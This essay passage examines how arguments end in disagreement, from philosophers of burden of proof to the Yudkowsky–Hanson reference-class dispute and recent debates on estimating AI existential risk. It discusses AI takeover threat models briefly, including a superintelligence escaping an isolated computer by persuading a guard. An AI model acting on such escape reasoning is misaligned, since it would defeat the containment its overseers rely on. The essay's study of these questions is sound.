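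Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), argues instead that people can resolve a disagreement rationally by suspending judgment. Suppose two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and each finds support in an equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Both should suspend judgment until they have a reason to distrust one of the books. That ends their disagreement, even though they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same applies to whether groups have moral claims, because the evidence favours one side, the other, or neither, and there is a rational response in each case.

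Henderson (2020) objects that Feldman's reply depends on one interpretation of Fogelin, and that on another, Fogelin is mainly concerned with the role of common ground in arguing. People with no common ground may be unable to show each other that the evidence is balanced. And a university that suspends judgment still has to decide which applicants to admit this year. Still, Feldman's argument is a serious problem for anyone who says "everybody has to assume something, so I may assume what I like". If neither assumption has better support, both people should hold theirs less firmly.

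The commenters on Yudkowsky's list discussed a harder case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A supposed psychic passes a test, and a believer sees proof of psychic powers while a sceptic sees cheating. Suppose both put the chance that the man is a cheat at 1%, but the believer puts the chance that he has real powers at 10% and the sceptic puts it at one in a million. If he could not have passed by luck, and a cheat would be as likely to pass as a real psychic, the believer ends up about 91% sure of the powers and the sceptic more than 99.9% sure of the cheating. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they now disagree more than they did before the test.

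They can still continue. If they repeat the test with precautions that would stop 999 cheats in a thousand, a pass multiplies the odds of real powers against cheating by 1,000. The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 10,000 up to 1 to 10, and passing a second test with equally strict but unrelated precautions would take them to 100 to 1. One commenter asked whether the sceptic would simply assume the precautions had a flaw he couldn't find. He might, and if he thinks one cheat in a hundred knows a trick that beats every precaution, repeated passes can raise his odds at most a hundredfold, to 1 to 100. But the two of them can then discuss what the trick might be and design a test to rule it out.

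Two commenters agreed, after a long dispute about assumptions, that raising them halts a conversation only if someone refuses to go further than "my assumptions are self-evident". Someone who says "we differ in our assumptions, so let's compare them" has suggested what to do next. Suppose two neighbours disagree about why their street floods, one assuming that the drains are blocked and the other that the river is too high. On the next wet night when the river is low, the first would expect a flood and the second a dry street. If the street stays dry, the first neighbour can suppose that somebody secretly cleared the drains, but his theory is then more complicated and has still failed to predict what happened. People can't test moral assumptions with predictions like these, but they can ask what else follows from them. For example, anyone who holds that only individuals have moral claims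 has to say whether a tribe can still claim land under a treaty once everyone who signed it is dead.

A questioner can always ask "why?" once more. *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue* (Rhode 2017) examines whether any claim is exempt from this demand for support. Under what Rhode calls dialogical egalitarianism, anyone who asserts something must support it or withdraw it if questioned. Under dialogical foundationalism, some claims, perhaps "I feel happy" or "1 − 1 = 0", need no support until the questioner gives a reason to think them false.

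Rhode finds that the arguments of principle fail on both sides. Some critics of egalitarianism say that it leads to scepticism because the demand for support never ends. Rhode replies that the duty to support a claim arises only when somebody asks, and that failing to convince a persistent questioner doesn't oblige anyone to give up the belief. Other critics say that questioning 1 − 1 = 0 is absurd, but this assumes that some claims are exempt, which is the point in dispute. Egalitarians who call the exemption dogmatic also assume their conclusion, that no claim is exempt.

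Rhode therefore asks which rule is more useful, and limits the question to analytic philosophy. Rhode classified 95% of 110 articles from 22 leading journals as attempts to persuade an opponent, and concluded that philosophers should support whatever the opponent questions. The figure depends on Rhode's judgment alone, although Rhode rechecked a fifth of the articles and changed nothing. The conclusion doesn't apply to people who have to act. A criminal court presumes innocence because it needs a verdict even when the evidence is incomplete, and a family deciding tonight whether to drive through snow must also choose with incomplete evidence.

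Rhode's distinction between believing a claim and asserting it also suggests an honest way to stop. Someone who has no more support to offer can say, "I still think so, but I can't show you why, so let's leave it out of the argument." They still believe the claim but no longer assert it, so the other person doesn't have to accept it.

Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, arguing that people often shouldn't engage with a counterargument, even if they can't find anything wrong with it. Nearly everyone would accept this for a trick proof that 1 equals 0. Fantl extends it to controversial subjects, including psychic powers. People who know little statistics should expect some misleading statistical arguments to look flawless to them, so looking flawless to them is weak evidence that an argument is right. If they know its conclusion is false, they shouldn't be willing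 to lose confidence because of it, and Fantl thinks debating without that willingness is often insincere or disrespectful.

Fantl's advice is sound for people who do know the answer. But people who are mistaken and feel certain will think it applies to them too, and they are the ones who most need to hear the counterargument. The advice also doesn't support the appeal to permanent unknowability, because someone who leaves an argument on Fantl's grounds claims to know the answer and can't consistently add that no one can know it.

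### When the charge itself ends the debate

People can also build the right to ignore critics into a theory. The philosopher Peter Suber called this logical rudeness in his 1987 essay *Logical Rudeness*. The LessWrong wiki's entry of the same name quotes his account of the two main types. In one, believers apply a theory that justifies dismissing critics, such as a theory of error or insanity. For example, someone whose religion teaches that sin blinds people to the truth can attribute every objection to blindness. In the other, they explain criticism as behaviour instead of answering it. A psychoanalyst whose patient rejects an interpretation may look for the cause of the patient's "resistance" and never ask whether the patient is right.

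Suber observes that these replies only protect the believer from having to change their mind, and don't protect the theory from refutation. Nor do they show that the theory is false, since sin might really blind people. He also sees a conflict between people's desire to be free to hold any theory, even a rude one, and their desire for productive debate.

Yudkowsky's wider use of the term doesn't depend on such a theory. It also covers switching arguments, weakening a claim without saying so, and giving a reason that isn't one's main reason. Suppose a man tells his wife that he won't move to another town because of the commute. When his employer lets him work from home, he says that the schools are bad. If his real reason is that he doesn't want to live far from his mother, his wife has wasted her time on the commute and the schools. The invented early meeting doesn't waste anyone's time this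 way, because nobody will try to refute it.

Suber adds that using a critic's rudeness as an excuse to ignore the criticism is itself rude. The same is true of calling a reply a conversation halter. Anyone who has learned Yudkowsky's list can treat certain replies as flawed and dismiss the people who make them. They can also explain why people make them, because Yudkowsky says that a person who asks "How can we know?" doesn't much want to know. Suppose a health minister announces that a screening programme will save 500 lives a year, and a statistician asks, "How can we know that?" If the minister calls this an appeal to humility, he has explained why she asked instead of answering her. She may have been about to point out that the trial followed only 300 people.

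Something similar happened when the philosopher Maarten Boudry asked students to look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, he recalls that they "hurled labels and considered the job done", and that most of the fallacies they reported didn't survive a closer look. The assignment rewarded finding some, so people may be slower to allege fallacies outside the classroom. But Boudry also has an explanation that applies there. A strict definition of a fallacy fits almost nothing people really say, while a loose one also fits good arguments. For example, it is a fallacy to say that a drug study must be wrong because the manufacturer paid for it, but the funding is a good reason to be cautious about the results.

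Conversation halters have the same problem. If calling a remark a halter requires proof that the speaker meant to cut off debate, hardly any remark will qualify, but if the words alone are enough, the statistician's question counts as a halter.

One reader of Boudry's essay objected that life is short, and asked whether people are supposed to construct a reasonable argument for an opponent who can't. They aren't, but they can give that as their reason for leaving without accusing anyone of anything. David Schraub's *Deliberation and Dismissal* compares brushing aside uncomfortable claims to a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to throw out a lawsuit before considering the evidence. A judge decides whether the grounds for dismissal are good enough, whereas in a conversation the person who says "that's a halter" usually decides this alone.

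The minister would do better to treat the question as sincere and say where the figure of 500 comes from and how uncertain it is. If the statistician wanted to know, she can examine his answer. If she ignores it and repeats "but how can we know?", he can fairly say that she isn't responding to it, and anyone listening can check whether that is true. He doesn't need to use the label or guess at her motives.

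The label "conversation halter" is safer when people apply it to their own remarks, because they aren't using it to avoid answering a critic. Someone about to say "who's to say, really?" can ask whether they would say it if they were winning the argument. But people can't always tell whether they are tired of an argument or losing it.

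## The charge in arguments about AI risk

Four days after posting his list, Yudkowsky used it against people who disagreed with him about AI. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (24 February 2010) concerns the intelligence explosion, a possible event in which an AI able to redesign itself quickly becomes far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky expected this to happen. Two other people had based different forecasts on history, without working through how such an AI would behave.

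One was a LessWrong user, taw, who argued that belief in a coming "Singularity" belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which have a success rate of 0%. The other was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an enormous change, but a different one. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and farming societies every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that after the next jump in growth rate, the economy would double every one to two weeks.

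Both were taking an outside view. Each had picked a set of past cases, called a reference class, to compare the new case with. An inside view starts instead from the details and causes of the case itself.

Neither forecast follows from its data alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson put the speed-up from farming to industry at about 60 times. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, and one as large as the jump from hunting to farming would cut it to about three weeks, so his forecast of one to two weeks must rest on more than these ratios. As for taw's 0%, a run of failures doesn't make success impossible. Under Laplace's rule, which assumes no prior knowledge of the rate, someone who has seen *n* failures and no successes should give the next case a chance of 1 in *n* + 2. After a hundred failed prophecies, that is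 just under 1%, which is still worth discussing if the new world might be terrible.

### From homework to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases went, sometimes gives the better forecast. In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who simply said when they expected to finish averaged four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past. They would have forecast better by asking only when they had finished last time.

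Yudkowsky thinks stopping is justified there because the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces are at work each time. He compares the new case to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished them only one or two days early, the claim that "this time will be different" deserves little weight.

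Hanson's growth figures may support a forecast, but they don't show that people who think about how a self-improving AI would work forecast worse than people who don't. The evidence for that comes from students and shoppers, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it applies to forecasts about AI.

Yudkowsky's test of resemblance is too easy to pass on its own. Hanson's cases are the size of brains, the number of hunters and the output of economies, which differ so much from each other that almost anything could join them without standing out. The test has to be combined with Yudkowsky's other conditions, that there are many cases and that similar causes produced them, and Hanson's four growth modes are too few to meet the first of these.

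The outside view also works for things other than homework. A commenter on taw's post pointed out that people have repeatedly expected growth to stop because some resource, such as coal in the 1890s, was about to run out. Anyone who had ignored the details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2 to 3% a year. Yudkowsky agreed that the examples were good but suspected cherry-picking, and asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet. The reply was that none of these had changed the long-run trends. So the outside view may predict economic growth well but be bad at predicting which inventions people will make. An intelligence explosion would be both an invention and a change in the growth rate, so this record doesn't show which kind of forecast to trust.

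### Hanson's reply

Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments, had offered much more than one projection, and had kept discussing the subject long after making that projection. He couldn't see how anyone could call that trying to halt the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually do that, but maintained that he had in this post, and that taw had done it more blatantly.

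In the passage Yudkowsky objected to, Hanson wrote that people keep taking the inside view even after warnings, because it lets them show off what they know, and that readers should expect to hear "excuses" for why the next jump is an exception. This does make anyone who mentions a detail look vain. But Hanson ended the passage by recommending "a wary open mind", and Yudkowsky's paraphrase, that we should accept the estimate outright, is harsher.

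Another commenter distinguished trying to halt a conversation from predicting that the other side's evidence will be weak. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", were poorly grounded, and by saying so he told Yudkowsky what would change his mind. Hanson likewise said that many kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that pointing this out isn't an attempt to end the conversation. Yudkowsky didn't object to the point in that form, but he still thought it unfair to let people explore an inside view and then make them lose prestige for relying on it. As the other commenter noted, though, anyone who says that evidence is weak lowers the standing of whoever offered it, at least a little, so if that made a remark a halter, nobody could criticise evidence without using one.

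They still disagreed about who may choose the reference class, and what others may say once someone has chosen it. Yudkowsky suggested one of his own, grouping self-improving AI with the start of life and the start of human design. By that comparison, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. He called trading reference classes like this "reference class tennis" and preferred not to play, because whatever happens, people can say afterwards which earlier event it resembled.

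Hanson and Yudkowsky also had this argument about aliens. Hanson thought past contacts between societies were the obvious guide to how meeting aliens would go. Yudkowsky asked why the guide shouldn't be a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improves, which would predict very peaceful aliens. He didn't believe this, but was showing that people can search for a reference class that supports what they already think, then present the result as neutral history.

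Yudkowsky seems right that any choice of reference class is open to challenge. To defend a choice, people have to say which similarities matter, and that usually means talking about causes, which the outside view was supposed to set aside. His alternative is to reason from causes to "weak, vague predictions", but vague predictions are hard to check. Hanson proposed comparing the abstractions on each side by how reliable and ambiguous they are and how well they have worked before. Two people could easily do that and also follow Yudkowsky's proposal, which was to list the past events without their labels and see how much they imply.

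It is not yet settled whether AI will improve itself without human intervention. Lee and Thompson (2026) include the question of whether this will begin in 2027 in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society needs more evidence on the prospects of self-improvement.

People still choose reference classes for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group it with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They also give an argument for the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. A critic can dispute that by looking for firms in which AI has removed the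 delays.

### "No one can foresee those futures!"

People have long appealed to permanent unknowability in debates about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), an essay first posted on his blog Marginal Revolution that March, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about whether AI would destroy humanity. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing had much idea what it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He also argued that destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society holds together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. He didn't think "arguing back" on the pessimists' terms was the right response, and he advised readers not to take their bait.

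The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how this will go, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and looked for a version of Cowen's argument that would justify a much lower figure. One candidate was the base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions so far had killed everybody. Alexander replied that whenever a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, the earlier one died out, which gives a base rate of about 100%. He wanted people to explain why inventions were the better comparison, not to believe the 100% figure.

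Cowen had also called extinction one distant possibility among many. Alexander responded by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that wouldn't make the danger 1%. Splitting "the aliens are friendly" into twenty kinds of friendliness would lengthen the list without making the aliens any safer.

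The same objection applies to Alexander's own rule that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Suppose the statements are that AI kills everyone, that it kills some people but not all, and that it kills no one. Exactly one must be true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the rule makes them add up to 150%. Total uncertainty therefore isn't enough to determine a probability. Alexander's main demand doesn't depend on the rule, though. Cowen was confident enough to call the risk distant, so he had some estimate in mind, and others could reasonably ask what it was and where it came from.

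Alexander was less fair about the "therefore", because Cowen didn't say that ignorance makes AI safe. Cowen himself raised the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about the landing. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option, because the calm period Americans had lived through was ending anyway. If stopping AI is as unpredictable as continuing, uncertainty alone favours neither. Alexander passed over this argument. Its weak point is that Cowen made forecasts only in AI's favour. He expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and thought it might extend American dominance. If no one can predict even the medium-term results of such a technology, Cowen had no basis for those forecasts.

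So the essay contains a halter, the advice not to take the bait, next to an argument that others could answer. Cowen also stayed in the conversation. A blog post of 30 March, *AI risks* (2023), already links to his reply to Alexander. On another occasion he complained that nobody had built a model of existential risk from AI in twenty years, and invited people to show him theirs. One reader named several models by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and others. Those models mostly estimate when powerful AI will arrive or how fast it will improve, which is relevant to the probability that it kills everyone but doesn't give that probability.

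### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Researchers now often discuss the question in terms of "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and each figure reflects one person's judgment about matters such as how hard AI will be to control. "Doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control, depending on who is using the term.

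That last problem is partly curable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people have to define before they state a probability: the event, the setting, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. It also separates a catastrophe, C, from a permanent loss of humanity's potential, E. The probability of E is then

$$P(E) = P(C) \times P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

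The last term covers the possibility that people could lose control of their future gradually, without any catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, the chance that humanity never recovers from one at 10%, and the chance of a gradual loss at 3%. The total is 2% (10% of 20%) plus 3%, or 5%. Two people who agree on all these estimates may still answer "20%" and "5%" because they interpret the question differently.

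Definitions don't supply the numbers, however. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four component probabilities, says no expert estimates are known for any of them, and uses rough guesses for illustration. It declines to predict which scenario is right. Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that such figures are speculation presented as measurement and that governments shouldn't rely on them.

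Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is closer to "our estimate is too rough to decide about the bridge" than to "no one can know". They explained what was wrong with the estimates and announced further essays on what policymakers should use instead. But one of their readers pointed out that if the forecasts are too poor to justify restricting AI, they are also too poor to show that restrictions would increase the danger. The reader suggested policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. This works for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, but it can't settle whether to halt the training of a powerful model.

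Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that disagreement partly follows experts' exposure to the main safety arguments. The survey also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Exposure might change minds because the arguments are good, or people who already worry about AI might read more about its risks.

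Either way, someone could easily use the finding as a halter by telling any doubter to read the literature first, then treating continued doubt as proof of not having read enough. Field's survey doesn't use the result this way. Yudkowsky once responded to a long critique of his views by saying it was "kinda long" and asking for its strongest part, instead of demanding more reading. A reader was indignant that someone who had taken the trouble to engage got such an answer. But Yudkowsky accepts lack of time as a reason for stopping, and his question gave the critic an easy way to continue.

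### Charges from 2025 and 2026

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) directly accuse people who warn of AI risk of making unfalsifiable claims. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers too little evidence. No observation could count against an unfalsifiable claim, so a person who makes one in effect leaves critics nothing to say.

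Whether the label fits depends partly on who is arguing. In an earlier dispute about the same complaint, a LessWrong commenter compared the pessimists to people who watch a room burn and say that the dog inside will die. They can test that view against people who expect the fire to go out, but if their opponents expect a bigger fire and a living dog, neither side can test its view until the end. Another commenter objected that a theory which allows any outcome is still worse than one which rules some out. That is true, but "everyone dies" does rule some outcomes out. It can only be checked too late to be useful, so it would help if the pessimists said what they expect to see earlier.

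Besides applying the label, Barnett and colleagues dispute the book's arguments. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which gave people desires that no longer help them pass on their genes. They reply that developers can adjust a model far more finely than evolution adjusts a genome. They also reject the idea that people will get only one try at making a powerful AI safe, because developers have made successive models safer by trial and error. A defender on LessWrong answered that progress with weak models doesn't change the situation with the first model strong enough to kill everyone. That reply addresses the objection, but it raises the question of how strong a model would have to be before its good behaviour counted as evidence.

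"A superintelligence would find a way" can end an argument about AI risk without settling it. Suppose an engineer proposes to run a dangerous AI on computers with no outside connection, and is told only that it would find a way out. The reply has some merit, since anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. But that confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, and we have no such record for superintelligences. Whoever gives the reply should at least describe one route, such as persuading a guard, so that the engineer can try to close it.

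The charge is also made in the other direction. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The accusation covers industry leaders who warn about AI as well as those who celebrate it. If something is bound to happen, there seems to be no point in discussing whether to allow it. In September 2026, one of the most prominent of these leaders, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. His call makes sense only if people can influence the pace, but it doesn't answer critics who ask whether to build the technology at all.

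"China will build it anyway" is a more specific version. Qi (2026) relays a Reuters report in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. In it, US House Speaker Mike Johnson says that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi doesn't accuse Johnson of cutting off debate, so this too is only an illustration. His remark gives a reason that people can weigh. It would become a halter if he refused to consider whether the United States could slow down without falling behind.

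Amodei had already offered an answer to that. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in his essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing's hostile response counts somewhat in Johnson's favour, because it makes an agreement look less likely. But a slower pace is a different proposal from a moratorium, so an objection to a moratorium doesn't rule out slowing down. In the remarks that Qi relays, Johnson addresses only the moratorium.

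Critics also dismiss the warnings by pointing to who gives them. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that Amodei and other leaders who back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger can be catastrophic. This charge against people who stop at the motive is fair, although their suspicion has some basis. In early 2025, *The Economics of p(doom)* observed that Amodei and other heads of AI companies had mentioned risks of roughly 10 to 25% while developing AI as fast as before.

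How much a person's motive matters depends on what they are asking others to accept. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who has only that number has good reason to consider where Hubinger works, though it isn't obvious which way his job would bias him. If he explains his reasoning, they can examine that instead. Someone who suspects that Amodei wants a slowdown to hold back competitors can ask which of the proposed rules would slow Anthropic too.
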